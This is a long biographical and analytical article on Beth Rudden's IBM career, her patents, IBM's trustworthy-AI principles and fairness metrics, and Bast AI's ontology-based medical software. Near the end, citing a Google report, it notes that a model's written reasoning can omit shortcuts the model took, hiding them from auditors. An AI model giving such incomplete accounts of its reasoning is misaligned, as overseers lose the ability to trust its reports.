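# The career of Beth Rudden, from IBM Distinguished Engineer to founder of Bast AI

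## Education, early work at IBM and patents

Beth Rudden is a data scientist and technology executive in Denver, Colorado, who founded the software company Bast AI in 2022. She trained in classics and archaeology. Before founding Bast AI, she spent about two decades at IBM, where she became a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical executive rank, and worked on what the company calls Trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are explainable, fair, robust, transparent and protective of privacy. Bast AI sells an alternative to black-box models, which are models, such as large neural networks, whose path from input to output people cannot easily follow.

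Most published information about Rudden's career comes from interviews and short biographies. The biographies overlap so much that they probably draw on text from Rudden or her company. Patents are the best check on these accounts because they include dates, inventors' names and a technical description.

### Classics and archaeology

Rudden has a classics degree from Florida State University and a master's in anthropology from the University of Denver, according to *Five questions for Beth Rudden* (2023), an interview in the University of Colorado staff newsletter CU Connections, and *Beth Rudden*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the same university. Neither source gives a year for either degree. She told CanvasRebel, an online magazine that interviews founders, that her branch of anthropology was archaeology.

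Archaeologists learn much of what they know about an object from where it lay. A small clay lamp found on a dig, for example, shows only its clay, its maker's technique and its rough style when studied on its own. But suppose it lay in a layer of ash under an unbroken tiled floor, next to a coin struck in AD 80. The coin must have been there before the floor was laid, so the floor dates from AD 80 or later. Fish bones and cooking pots in the same ash suggest a kitchen. If the lamp had lain beside a skeleton, it would more likely have been a grave gift. If the excavator lifts the lamp without recording the layer, this evidence is lost for good, even though the lamp is undamaged.

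Rudden told CanvasRebel that data is an "artifact of human experience", which people generate directly or through systems they designed. She argued for using data "in situ", the archaeologist's term for a find still in its place. SiliconANGLE's *Former archaeologist differentiates IBM data science with storytelling* (2018) quotes her as saying, "Data represents human behavior." In a hypothetical service-desk log, one team closes its tickets in four minutes on average. The team may work fast, or a bonus for quick closing may lead staff to close each ticket and open a new one for the same fault. The numbers look identical in both cases, and only someone who knows the rules under which staff filled in the log can tell them apart.

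The provenance of a piece of data is the record of where it came from and what people have since done to it. Rudden described lineage and provenance to CU Connections as the ability to "triangulate a source and tell its origin story". *Beth Rudden*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser WeAreDevelopers, traces her interest in the subject to archaeology.

The comparison is imperfect because a layer of soil stays in place until someone digs it up, whereas often nobody recorded the circumstances of a database entry, and careful reading cannot recover them. Rudden raises a similar concern in *Beyond AI's Blackbox*, from the podcast The Human Layer, where she objects to people who freeze a piece of data in time and assume they now know everything about the person behind it. All these statements date from 2018 or later, so they are better evidence of how she explains her early work in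 retrospect than of what she thought while doing it.

### From reporting systems to Distinguished Engineer

Rudden told CanvasRebel that she started as a programmer in the dot-com era and went on to build reporting systems at IBM. These systems gather figures from many databases and present them to managers as tables and charts. She remembers language as the recurring problem, because people struggled to explain what they needed and everyone used different jargon.

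For example, two departments can answer a request for "revenue by customer" with correct reports that disagree. Sales may count every office that signs a contract as a customer, while finance counts the parent company that pays the bill. Rudden links this experience and her training in languages to her interest in ontologies. In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. An ontology for this company would state that an office belongs to a parent company and signs a contract, so each department could see which count it was asking for.

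Rudden told CanvasRebel that other Distinguished Engineers, IBM Fellows (the rank above) and senior business leaders scrutinised her work for promotion to Distinguished Engineer, and also mentored and coached her. They weighed her projects, patents and papers, as well as the business value she could generate. This is a candidate's account and IBM's own criteria may differ, though WeAreDevelopers adds that she also sat on IBM promotion boards. Because patents counted towards the rank, ambitious IBM engineers had a good reason to file them.

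The biographies give no year for her appointment as Distinguished Engineer, but she held the rank by 21 December 2018, when SiliconANGLE used the title in a report from an IBM conference in Boston. theCUBE (2019), the same company's video programme, introduced her as Distinguished Engineer and Principal Data Scientist in GTS, IBM's Global Technology Services division. Rudden also speaks of seven years as a global technical executive. If those years ran up to the launch of Bast AI in October 2022, they began around 2015, but this is an estimate because she does not say when she left IBM.

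Her total length of service is murkier, partly because the figures in circulation measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CanvasRebel | "20 years ago" | When her work at IBM began, in an interview after October 2022 |
| CanvasRebel | Seven years | Time as a global technical executive at IBM |
| CU Connections | Over 20 years | Experience in IT and data science |
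| Silicon Flatirons | Over two decades | Expertise in IT leadership and cognitive science |
| WeAreDevelopers | Twenty-five years | Time at IBM |

Only two of these figures refer to her whole time at IBM: CanvasRebel's 20 years and WeAreDevelopers' 25. Counting back 25 years from 2022 gives 1997, in the middle of the dot-com boom, while counting back 20 from the CanvasRebel interview gives 2002 at the earliest, after the crash. Maryville University (2023) stated that Rudden began her career at IBM when it announced her election to its board of trustees. If that is right, and if she was also a programmer in the dot-com years, the longer figure fits better. But both could easily be round numbers, and the dated records do not go back far enough to settle the question. One firm early date is 24 May 2013, when IBM filed a patent application that names her as an inventor.

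### Thirty patents under two names

The Patent Leaderboard database, with data to the end of 2025, lists her as two separate people. *Mary E. Rudden* has 29 US patents, dated from December 2014 to August 2024, and *Beth Rudden* has one, from May 2019.

Beth Rudden and the inventor Mary E. Rudden are almost certainly the same person. The only patent under Beth Rudden is "Identifying digital private information and preventing privacy violations", with Dennis Anthony Perpetua Jr. and Bernard Freund as co-inventors. In March 2022 the Patent Office granted a second patent with the same title and co-inventors, but under the name Mary E. Rudden. Both entries list Rudden's home as Denver. Maryville University's announcement about Beth Rudden also mentions a patent that "supports the control of access to files", and the earliest patent under Mary E. Rudden is titled "Control of access to files".

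The 30 patents have only 23 distinct titles. Three share the title "Data security across data residency restriction boundaries", and five other titles appear twice. Companies commonly follow one application with another that uses the same description but claims a different part of the invention, so the patent count overstates the number of separate ideas.

Biographies give higher totals, with over 30 patents in CU Connections and WeAreDevelopers and over 50 in Silicon Flatirons. CU Connections published its figure before a conference in August 2023, when Rudden had 24 US patents. Six of the thirty came after that conference.

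Applications could account for the difference. Trea's *Mary E. Rudden*, an entry in another patent database, lists 30 published applications and 29 grants. Four of the application titles do not appear among the grants; they concern content delivery networks, "upskill management", training prompted by a user's activity, and control of an electronic payment account. A second application on identifying related messages also lacks a grant of its own. Adding these five to the thirty gives 35, all of which were public, as patents or applications, by mid-2023.

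The total of "over 50" patents is harder to account for. It might include foreign patents, since the knowledge-graph patent cites a 2020 search report on an international application that appears to be its counterpart abroad. However, an international application is only a step towards patents in individual countries. Somebody may instead have added applications to grants, which would count most inventions twice. Trea's two lists have 59 entries altogether. No biography explains its total. Public records support a figure of 30 US patents.

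Each of these patents names at least two other inventors, so none can show what Rudden contributed alone. Her co-inventors do reflect a change in her work. Arun Balasubramanyan, an IBM inventor in Chennai, is on all four of the patents issued under Mary E. Rudden from 2014 to 2018, which deal with file access, dashboards, database queries and service metrics. Craig Trim, a Californian, is on 17 of the 29 in the full list at Patent Leaderboard. The patents with Trim shift towards language, graphs and the movement of data across borders, though some cover toxicology, food allocation and staff turnover. Patent Leaderboard lists 21 of the 29 as assigned to IBM and eight to Kyndryl, the company formed when IBM separated its infrastructure services business in 2021. That business had been part of Global Technology Services, Rudden's division in 2018 and 2019, so the Kyndryl patents are not evidence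 that she worked at Kyndryl.

### A dashboard that adapts to its user

The best surviving record of Rudden's early reporting work is US patent 9,250,760, issued in February 2016. The application, *Customizing a Dashboard Responsive to Usage Activity* (Balasubramanyan, Rudden and Schaefer, 2014), addresses a common problem with dashboards, which are screens of business figures shared by many people. Because a dashboard has to serve all its users, it doesn't suit any of them very well. The proposed system tracks what each person does repeatedly and builds a shortcut to it.

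The user first decides which parts of the dashboard the program may record. In the inventors' example, the screen has five panels and the user allows recording on three. If the user then filters data in two of those three panels and in one other, the program logs only the filters in the two permitted panels. The log holds the links the user follows, the data they open and the filters they apply.

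Next the program compares the log with preset thresholds, which can differ from one person or group to another. For example, a user might have opened the same set of data six times, above a threshold of four, and applied a filter eight times, above a threshold of seven. When the user next opens the dashboard, the program displays a version with a shortcut that leads straight to the data or applies the filter. It can also highlight figures, rearrange the panels or adjust the layout for a phone.

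The program relies only on counting, with no machine learning. Anyone with access to the log and the threshold could explain why a shortcut appeared, for example because there had been six visits and the minimum was four. Yet the program Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe does not show that reason to the user. This makes the application hard to read as early work on explainable AI, which aims to let people find out why a system gave a particular output. The user's control over what the program records does, however, anticipate the attention to privacy in the later patents.

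A companion patent deals with reports that are too demanding to run. The first version, US 9,892,179, was issued in February 2018 as "Managing queries in business intelligence platforms", with Balasubramanyan, Yuntao Liu, Pamela Prinz and John Tobasco as co-inventors. A second patent with the same title (Balasubramanyan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system handles a query that exceeds a limit. The system produces a shorter report that stays within the limit and asks the user to accept or reject it. If the user rejects it, the system rewrites the query for a different program, which extracts data, transforms it and loads it elsewhere, and runs from another geographical region. The user then receives the report.

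### Repairing a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as Router 12 "is located in" Denver. An ontology often supplies its categories. *Automated Resolution of Over and Under-Specification in a Knowledge Graph* (Trim, Rudden and colleagues, 2022) defines a knowledge graph as including both an ontology and a reasoner, which is software that derives new facts from stored ones. If the ontology classifies every router as a network device, the reasoner can conclude that Router 12 is a network device without anyone entering that fact.

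The patent, US 11,475,318, concerns categories of the wrong size. A graph is under-specified when a category is too broad to be useful, as when routers, printers and desk chairs all sit under "equipment". It is over-specified when the categories are too fine, so that one model of printer in one colour has a category to itself. IBM filed the application in May 2019, and the patent issued to Kyndryl in October 2022. The method runs as follows:

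1. The server takes a knowledge graph in which similar entities form clusters.
2. It looks for a cluster that is far larger than its neighbours and treats the size as a sign of under-specification.
3. It searches the underlying data for parent-and-child wording, such as "a router is a network device", and turns the frequent pairs into sub-classes.
4. Where it finds no such hierarchy, it looks for siblings, meaning entities with similar relations to other things, and makes sub-classes from those.
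5. It rebuilds the graph with the new sub-classes.
6. It looks for clusters with too few members and folds them into a broader one, either automatically or with a person overseeing the change.
7. It produces a report or other output from the revised graph.

In the inventors' example, one of three clusters holds 81.5% of the data. The method divides that cluster into two proper child categories and a remainder that it cannot break down further.

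The formula for detecting oversized clusters contains an error. The application text at uspto.report defines the degree of under-specification as δ = χ − η, where χ is a cluster's expected size and η is its actual size. The server is meant to flag a cluster when δ is at least zero and also at least some threshold. In the example, an even split among three clusters would put 33.3% in each, but one cluster holds 81.5%, so δ = 33.3 − 81.5 = −48.2 and the server would not flag it. Reversing the subtraction gives 48.2, so the server would correctly flag the cluster. The inventors must have intended this, since the surrounding text is all about clusters that are too large.

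The inventors also rely rather heavily on an empty cluster. When the server rebuilds the graph, it makes room for one more cluster than the expected number, and if the extra one stays empty, the inventors take this as proof that no category is missing. But an empty cluster shows only that one way of grouping the data left nothing over, and another way might have left something.

The method's main appeal is that an analyst who knows nothing about a field, such as medicine, could still find the weak places in a graph of it. This also seems to be its most doubtful claim, because a large category is not always too vague. A hospital has far more patients than wards, and "patient" may be exactly as broad a category as the hospital needs. The server would flag it anyway, and somebody who knows hospitals would have to overrule the suggestion. Trim and colleagues partly allow for this by calling a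 dense cluster a likely case of under-specification and accepting that most real data sets will never be fully refined. They report no trial of how often the suggested sub-classes were correct.

The method lets an analyst trace a new sub-class back to the size of a cluster and the wording or relations that prompted the split, which nobody can readily do with a category inside a large neural network. Rudden kept working with ontologies after IBM, and Bast AI's software depends on them.

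## Workforce data and trustworthy AI at IBM

Before Kyndryl separated from IBM, Rudden was acting Chief Data Officer of the business and ran a programme to retrain its staff. She said she had 16 months to prepare about 110,000 people in 175 countries for new kinds of work. She gave this account in Women in AI Ethics' podcast interview *Responsible AI at Scale with Beth Rudden* after the separation, when she had already moved to IBM's consulting arm.

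### Matching employees to new skills

The separation took effect in November 2021, so a 16-month run-up would have started around July 2020. Rudden was already using AI to retrain IBM staff a year before that, according to theCUBE's *IBM harnesses AI to 'upskill' employees for the digital workplace* (2019). Her team used natural language processing (software that analyses ordinary text) to find employees who had the skills for a particular problem or the aptitude and enthusiasm to learn them. Those employees then took classes chosen to fill the gaps in their skills.

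Some of the data concerned how people worked together. Rudden told SiliconANGLE in 2018 that her team looked for words like "we" and "team", and for people who helped their colleagues. Such words alone are weak evidence of teamwork, since either a generous colleague or a demanding one might say "we need this by Friday". IBM also rewarded people who helped others, which gave staff a reason to use them.

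A 2019 article for the human resources association SHRM, written from IBM's perspective, describes a system that inferred employees' skills, and their level in each, from their "digital footprint" within the company. This may be a different project from Rudden's, because IBM had 18 uses of AI in human resources at about that time, according to the NZ Herald.

Rudden does not explain in these interviews how the software calculated aptitude. One common approach is to compare each employee with people already doing the job. Suppose a man's job title is "server support", but he has written data-processing scripts, answered colleagues' database questions and finished a statistics course. His record resembles those of the company's data scientists, so the program would give him a high score for data science.

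Rudden told Women in AI Ethics that the employee might then receive a suggestion to become a data scientist, a DevOps engineer (who automates the testing and release of software) or a site reliability engineer (who keeps online services running). She thought a wrong suggestion did little harm because, at worst, somebody took a class and learned something.

This argument doesn't account for suitable employees whom the software misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees would make good data scientists, and the software suggests the job to 150 people, 75 of whom are suited to it. The other 75 lose a few days to a class. But 25 suitable employees get no suggestion, and they could miss out on a new career if they need one to get into a course or a post. This risk was real, because in 2019 Rudden described the software as a way to identify internal candidates.

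Rudden proposed judging AI by how many people use its output. The programme is hard to assess by that standard because neither interview gives the number of employees who took a class, finished it or changed jobs. TheCUBE was a paid media partner of the IBM conference where it interviewed her.

Her workforce figures are higher than Kyndryl's. A company description on a 2022 MIT Technology Review event page lists more than 90,000 staff in over 100 countries. Departures, or staff who stayed with IBM, could explain much of the difference in headcount but are less likely to explain the difference in countries. IBM commonly says it has clients in more than 175 countries, so Rudden may have been quoting the parent company's figure.

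Rudden also gave theCUBE a mathematical argument for hiring a diverse team: "The wider your variance, the more standard your mean." She called this a theorem, but it isn't one. For a sample of a given size, more variance makes the average less reliable. She may have been thinking of a real result about group estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

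If the true answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their average guess is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, and the variance of their guesses is 9. So disagreement helps a group as long as its members' individual errors don't grow just as fast.

### Predicting who will leave

Rudden is one of the inventors on US patent 11,501,241, "System and method for analysis of workplace churn and replacement", where "churn" means staff turnover. Patent Leaderboard lists Craig Trim, Leo Kluger and Aman Buttan as the other inventors and dates the patent to 15 November 2022. According to Trea, the application became public on 6 January 2022, the same day as another of Rudden's, "Upskill management". US applications normally become public 18 months after the first filing, so IBM probably filed both around July 2020, when a 16-month run-up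 to the separation would have begun.

Turnover and retraining are related because a company can fill a vacancy by training a current employee. The database entries do not describe the patent's method, so it is unclear whether it predicts individual resignations or estimates vacancies across a department. The entries also do not show that IBM ever used the method.

IBM had a system for predicting which employees would resign. GlobalSpec's *IBM algorithm predicts worker flight with 95% accuracy* reports a claim by Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, that the system had saved roughly $300 million in retention costs. IBM kept the inputs secret. *A New Opportunity for Cost Cutting through People Analytics*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, assumes that they included time between promotions, commuting time and overtime. Neither source connects Rudden with the system.

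The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. If 50 of 1,000 employees leave in a year, a program that predicts nobody will leave is correct for 950 of them, or 95%, but identifies none of those who leave. Judging the system requires knowing how many of the leavers it identified and how many other people it wrongly flagged.

Rudden told Women in AI Ethics that it is much better to ask why people stay at a company. Predicting who will stay is equivalent to predicting who will leave, since an employee with a 20% chance of leaving has an 80% chance of staying, but explaining why people stay requires evidence about causes. Suppose employees who take courses tend to stay longer. The courses may have persuaded them to stay, or people who already planned to stay may have been more willing to sign up. IBM could find out by offering places to a random half of the applicants and comparing how many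 in each half later left. Rudden said in the same interview that she was exploring causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with these questions.

Her argument about low-stakes mistakes applies to predictions of turnover only if they lead to something harmless, such as an offer of training. A manager who wrongly believes that someone is about to resign may promote someone else and so provoke the resignation.

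### IBM's principles and pillars

In IBM's consulting business, Rudden was Talent Domain Leader and advised clients on their own use of AI. The principles she taught were IBM's. The company announced them in 2018 and set up an AI ethics board in 2019, according to IBM (2024), although Rudden traces the second principle to a policy that Rometty established in 2016. She gave them as follows:

- The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence.
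- Data and insights belong to their creator.
- New technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable.

Rudden illustrated the first with the example of a judge. She objected to software that predicts what sentence a defendant should receive, and suggested software that warns judges when their decisions get worse, for example after a missed lunch.

The second principle raises a question about her workforce programme, which used data that employees had created. Rudden said that people have a far better experience of AI when they have consented to the use of their data, but she did not say how the programme obtained that consent.

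IBM also had five "pillars" of trustworthy AI, which developed from the company's older values, according to Fortune (2021). Kelly Churchill, an IBM programme director, defines them in *Foundations of trustworthy AI*. The table pairs Churchill's definitions with hypothetical tests for software that suggests courses to employees.

| Pillar | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can inspect the technology and its algorithms | Every suggestion has a record of its data sources and software version |
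| Explainability | People can easily understand how the AI reached a conclusion | Nine in ten employees can correctly say why they received a suggestion |
| Fairness | The AI treats individuals and groups equitably | Suggestion rates for men and women stay within a set distance of each other |
| Robustness | The AI copes with exceptional conditions and attacks | Pasting fashionable keywords into a profile does not change the result |
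| Privacy | The AI protects raw data and the insights drawn from it | Managers cannot open an employee's aptitude score |

The tests are examples of what Rudden described as turning non-functional requirements into functional ones. A non-functional requirement is a general quality, such as "the system must be fair". A functional requirement is something specific the software must do, such as calculating suggestion rates each month and alerting a named person if the rates diverge. Rudden said a client might have 30 or 40 measures to show an auditor that a system was explainable. Someone still has to choose the measures and pass marks, and a system can pass a badly chosen test.

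IBM's list has since changed. *What is trustworthy AI?* (Gomstyn, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) adds interpretability, safety and security to the company's definition. It omits privacy from the definition but includes it in a longer list of common principles.

### What AI Fairness 360 calculates

IBM published free toolkits to help developers with this kind of measurement. Rudden listed AI Fairness 360 and others for explainability, robustness, documentation and uncertainty. She credited IBM's research division with building tools to look inside black-box models, and her own team sold services around the toolkits.

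AI Fairness 360 compares how a system treats different groups, for example when software suggests a data science course to some of a company's 500 employees and the company has records of who is suited to the work.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 300 |
| Recorded as suited | 30 | 75 |
| Received the suggestion | 30 | 75 |
| Suited and received it | 24 | 60 |

One of the toolkit's measures, disparate impact, divides one group's rate of good outcomes by the other's. The software suggests the course to 15% of the women and 25% of the men, so its ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring.

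A second measure, equal opportunity difference, counts only the people who are suited. The software found 24 of the 30 suited women and 60 of the 75 suited men, or 80% of each group. The difference is zero, so the software is perfectly fair by this measure.

Which result matters more depends on the records. If managers rarely gave women data projects, many women never had a chance to show that they were suited, and the second measure reflects the managers' bias. The toolkit cannot detect this from the table. Somebody has to find out how the managers filled in the records, and Rudden's archaeological approach to data would start there.

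The toolkit can also adjust the data before a developer trains a model on it. One method, reweighing, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. Of the 500 employees, 105, or 21%, are suited. At that rate, 42 women would be suited, but only 30 are recorded as suited, so each counts as 42 ÷ 30 = 1.4 people. Each suited man counts as 63 ÷ 75 = 0.84. With weights calculated the same way for the unsuited employees, both groups come out at 21%. The method assumes that the original difference should disappear, and a person has to decide whether it should.

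Rudden spent much of her consulting work teaching clients to understand such numbers. Her team ran simulations and showed clients test-retest reliability, meaning whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. She asked how anyone would tell a grandmother who qualified for surgery that she would not get it because the algorithm was right only 80% of the time.

Sometimes the problems started before any AI was involved. Rudden recalled asking one client's head of human resources what its staff in Costa Rica cost, and being told to ask the finance chief. When she asked the finance chief how a hurricane there would affect the staff and the business, he sent her back to human resources. An algorithm would not have helped until the two departments shared their data.

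At IBM, she described a study in which employees imagined themselves in the era of the Titanic. She used it to show how social rules shape data, saying that third-class passengers would not have got a lifeboat place "no matter what". This was an overstatement, since about a quarter of them survived, but class did affect who lived. A model trained on the passenger list would learn that pattern but not the reason for it.

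Rudden was confident that AI can be explained. She quoted a fellow Distinguished Engineer as saying that people who claim they cannot explain something "are not really working that hard", though she granted that the work is difficult and that a simple rules-based program is sometimes better. The quotation goes too far for large neural networks, because tools for explaining them often estimate which inputs mattered most, and these estimates can be wrong. They are also much less informative than the exact count and threshold that could explain a shortcut on Rudden's earlier dashboard.

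### Three claims about her record at IBM

Rudden told CU Connections in 2023 that she became interested in AI when she "started the Trustworthy Center for Excellence at IBM". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Phaedra Boinodiris* says Boinodiris, an IBM executive and Rudden's later co-author, leads IBM's similarly named Trustworthy AI Center of Excellence. Isdefe's *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a speaker profile from a Spanish engineering company, says Boinodiris co-founded IBM's Responsible AI practice but does not name the other founders. IBM's *Phaedra Boinodiris* confirms that she leads the practice but does not say who started it.

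These accounts are compatible with Rudden's, because one person can start a centre and another can lead it later, but they don't confirm hers. Her timing is also odd, since she was already working on AI at IBM in 2018. Either the centre is older than that or she was speaking loosely about when her interest began.

In an interview with Women in AI Ethics, Rudden said "we" used AI to cut an onboarding process from 15 days to 15 seconds. She did not name the client or say whether the process was for new employees. The two figures may not measure the same thing. If the 15 days were mostly time a request spent waiting in inboxes, most of the saving came from removing the queue. She cited no IBM record to support the figures.

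The largest claim about Rudden's work at IBM involves $2 billion, but its wording varies. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation speaker biography says she "made innovation with analytics and AI into a 2B$ business". Cognitive World prints the same sentence, so the two are probably not independent. Concordia's biography instead mentions a "pivotal role in IBM's $2 billion transformation".

These are different achievements, since a $2 billion business presumably has sales of that size, whereas a $2 billion transformation could be a programme that cost or saved that much. None of the biographies gives a year, a business unit or an IBM source. Even if the figure is right, it would describe the work of a large organisation, and Rudden's share is unknown. The claim in WeAreDevelopers that she founded IBM's data science profession is also weak, because the profile gives no date or detail.

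### Leaving IBM

Rudden was still at IBM after the Kyndryl separation in November 2021, and she launched Bast AI in October 2022, so she probably left between those dates. She told CU Connections that her client work had shown her that education was "the number one thing needed", and she left to see what she could do about it. She said that most people do not think in probabilities and need to understand that AI models produce statistical averages from large amounts of doubtful data.

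She gave that explanation the year after she founded the company, shortly before speaking at a conference on teaching. But it fits what she told Women in AI Ethics while still at IBM, that many people are not trained to think probabilistically and that her consulting services included "a lot of education". She has not explained why she needed to leave IBM to continue that work.

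## Founding Bast AI and how its software works

Rudden launched Bast AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She told CanvasRebel that she wanted to show a practical alternative to trusting black-box AI without question. The company is named after Bastet, an Egyptian cat goddess and protector. It calls its software a "Cat", short for Conversational AI Technology.

Rudden is chief executive and chair of Bast AI. Most profiles call her the founder. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, lists her as "CEO & Co-Founder", but its profile says she founded the company and names nobody else. *Bast AI Use Case* (De Figueiredo, 2026), an article on the blog of a data tool that Bast AI uses, introduces Thanh Lam as chief technology officer but not as a founder. The Constellation title may be a mistake.

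### A state grant

The only outside funding on record is a $250,000 grant from the Colorado Office of Economic Development and International Trade (OEDIT). VCBacked's *Bast AI* (2024), an entry in a database of startup funding, dates it to 16 May 2024. OEDIT's *The Colorado Office of Economic Development and International Trade announces grants* (2024) reports that a state commission approved awards to 34 companies and eight researchers that day. The University of Colorado reprinted the announcement with only ten of the 34 companies, under a heading for its own startups, so Bast AI's absence from that list is only weak evidence against the grant.

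The amount is plausible too. Colorado School of Mines (2023) gives $250,000 as the maximum for the state's early-stage company grants, and OEDIT's *Advanced Industries Accelerator Grant Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023-2024* records 59 of these grants, totaling $14.4 million, an average of about $245,000. Only the state's full list of recipients could confirm the award.

In 2024, companies receiving these grants had to provide a two-to-one match from outside the state government, according to the grants directory GrantExec. If Bast AI received the full $250,000 on those terms, it needed $500,000 from other sources. That is twice the total funding VCBacked lists, so the database entry looks incomplete. The money could have come from Rudden, customers or unannounced investors. None of these records give the company's revenue or number of employees.

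### From a general product to healthcare

Bast AI first presented itself as a maker of general-purpose tools. The podcast AppliedAI described the company's product as software that lets people create their own AI. Rudden told CanvasRebel that clients could install the "AI Engine" on their own hardware or in the cloud, then build applications using four programming interfaces, for analysis, chat, search and "method". Riderflex Podcast's *Guest Interview #460*, online by November 2024, still described the product as a platform for businesses in general.

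Rudden told The Human Layer that she began with medics in war zones because she had the opportunity, and that in 2023 one of her first clients asked for a version that would run on a device without an internet connection. In January 2026 the software company Boomi added to its marketplace a connection to Bast AI's medical knowledge base. Boomi's *Bast AI Medical Query Agent* (2026) lists paramedics as example users but does not show whether any use it.

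By September 2026, WeAreDevelopers was describing Bast AI as a builder of "traceable healthcare AI". The company seems to have shifted its emphasis to healthcare while still applying the same method elsewhere, since Rudden was discussing business software and education with the technology analyst Daniel Rasmus that May.

### From a handbook to an answer

Bast AI keeps its documents in DVC, or Data Version Control, which does for data files what version control does for computer code: it preserves earlier versions so that people can compare or restore them. De Figueiredo's article promotes DVC, which makes it more useful as a description of the design than as evidence that the design works well. It draws on a public discussion with Rudden and Lam, who described roughly this process:

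1. The team adds a source document to DVC. For the medic assistant, one source is the eighth edition of a medical handbook for pararescue, the US Air Force specialists who rescue and treat casualties.
2. A program splits the document into pages and saves each as both an image and text, with a record of where it came from.
3. The program turns the text into passages that the software can search, each linked to its page.
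4. Experts use an ontology to define the field's concepts and decide which answers belong to which questions. DVC keeps each version of the ontology.
5. When somebody asks a question, the software can return an answer with the page image, the handbook's title and edition, and the passages it used.

Text extraction can scramble content such as a table of doses, and the image of the original page lets the medic spot the error.

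For questions about procedures, the software follows the experts' links and returns the same answer every time. For less critical requests, such as an analogy or a simpler explanation, a language model writes a new answer from the sources.

Nishkam's *Expert Interview: "We Can Explain"* gives the example of a pararescue medic who asks about abdominal trauma and receives the exact procedure from an established protocol. The interview does not show the ontology behind this answer, but a simple one might list "belly" as another word for "abdomen", exposed bowel as a sign of evisceration, and evisceration as a kind of abdominal trauma. If the medic typed "belly wound, bowel showing", the software would display the handbook page that an expert had already linked to evisceration.

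A language model answering from its training has no such link. It builds an answer from patterns in its training text, which may include this handbook, an older edition and a first-aid forum. Many companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents for passages similar in meaning to the question, then gives them to the model.

| | Model alone | Model with RAG | Bast AI's fixed answers |
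|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the answer | Patterns from training | Passages similar to the question | A page chosen in advance by an expert |
| Same question asked twice | Answer may change | Wording may change | Same page, until somebody edits the ontology |
| What the medic can check | No particular source | The passages, if the software shows them | Page image, edition and version |
| Likely mistake | A plausible but invented step | A similar passage about a different injury | The wrong concept, and so the wrong page |

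Rudden objects to RAG because "semantic closeness isn't logical relevance", as she told Rasmus (2026) in *Beth Rudden, CEO & Chair of Bast.ai, on Ontology-Driven, Agentic AI*. Her best example comes from a nursing programme. Students wanted practice questions for a particular exam, but the syllabus was organised by week and the textbook by topic. Bast AI's ontology linked each exam to the weeks it covered and each week to its topics. If exam three covers weeks seven to nine, and those weeks deal with the heart and lungs, the software can find the right chapters, which a search for similar text could easily miss because they never mention exam three.

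Much of the traceability, however, doesn't depend on an ontology. An ordinary RAG system could also save page images, track versions and cite the passages it used. Bast AI stores its passages in a vector database, the usual technology for finding text with a similar meaning. The ontology adds a set of relations and approved answers that people decided on in advance.

This distinction also limits what Rudden told The Human Layer, that "we have no hallucinations". Software that displays a handbook page cannot add a false step to it, but a language model can still make a mistake when it writes an analogy or a simpler explanation from the correct page.

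### Structure instead of prompts

Rudden told Rasmus that companies have been trying to control AI in the wrong place. She described an internal auditor who has to explain why an AI system rejected a vendor's application. The auditor receives a confidence score and a feature-importance plot, which charts the inputs that most affected the result, and complains that this is only "a description of an answer". The chart might show that the vendor's age mattered a lot, but not which company rule made a young vendor unacceptable.

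She was equally critical of prompts that tell a model to be accurate or never to hallucinate, calling them "wishes, not controls". She would put the controls outside the model, in ontologies that define the terms, data scopes that limit the sources the software can use, and traces that record the sources and steps behind an answer. A hospital, for example, could remove last year's drug guidance from the files its chatbot searches instead of telling the chatbot to ignore it.

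Removing the file is more reliable because the software can't retrieve a document it doesn't have, but a language model could still repeat old guidance it may have learned in training. Rudden is also too dismissive of prompts. Telling a model to answer only from the supplied page doesn't guarantee that it will, but the instruction can change what it writes.

Rudden applies the argument to the law in *AI Deployment That Survives the Next Decade*, a 2026 essay for APQC, an organisation that studies business processes. She predicts that hospitals, banks and universities will have to show the basis for a specific decision about a specific person. She cites a May 2025 order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, and a January 2026 ruling that upheld an order to give the New York Times 20 million de-identified conversations.

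Those orders came from a copyright dispute and concerned records of what ChatGPT wrote. A company with an ordinary chatbot could comply with similar orders by keeping good logs, even if it couldn't explain any of the chatbot's answers. Rudden's prediction is more convincing for cases like the rejected vendor's, where somebody has a reason to challenge the decision itself.

The essay also warns against relying on "the best reasoning-display screen", meaning a display of the steps a model writes before it answers. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that a model's written reasoning can leave out shortcuts the model took, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would miss them.

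That supports her warning about displays, but it doesn't show that an ontology would prevent the shortcuts. Rudden told Rasmus that Bast AI's logs, unlike a reasoning display, don't use the words "thinking" and "reasoning" and instead list operations such as retrieving, comparing and ranking. People can check those operations, but when a language model writes the final answer, a list of the passages it received doesn't show how it used them.

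### The cost of an ontology

Building an ontology takes a lot of expert time. Rudden told Rasmus that Bast AI can set up its technology in minutes, but that a client's experts need about eight weeks to work through ten questions, including which sources to avoid and what could go wrong. The nursing project took a year. She argues that organisations have to understand their own problem anyway, and that they can keep the resulting ontology when they switch language models.

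She also claims that ontologies can cut computing by 70%, because the software sends the model less irrelevant text. Sending 3,000 words instead of 10,000, for example, would cut the input by 70%. But Rudden did not say what system she was comparing with or whether she had measured the saving across several clients. A fair calculation would also include the experts' time.

Maintenance could be the larger expense. Rudden argues that an organisation needs a library of ontologies, because its pharmacology and billing teams use overlapping concepts for different purposes. This is sensible, but when a hospital replaces a drug, somebody may have to update several ontologies and check that they are still consistent.

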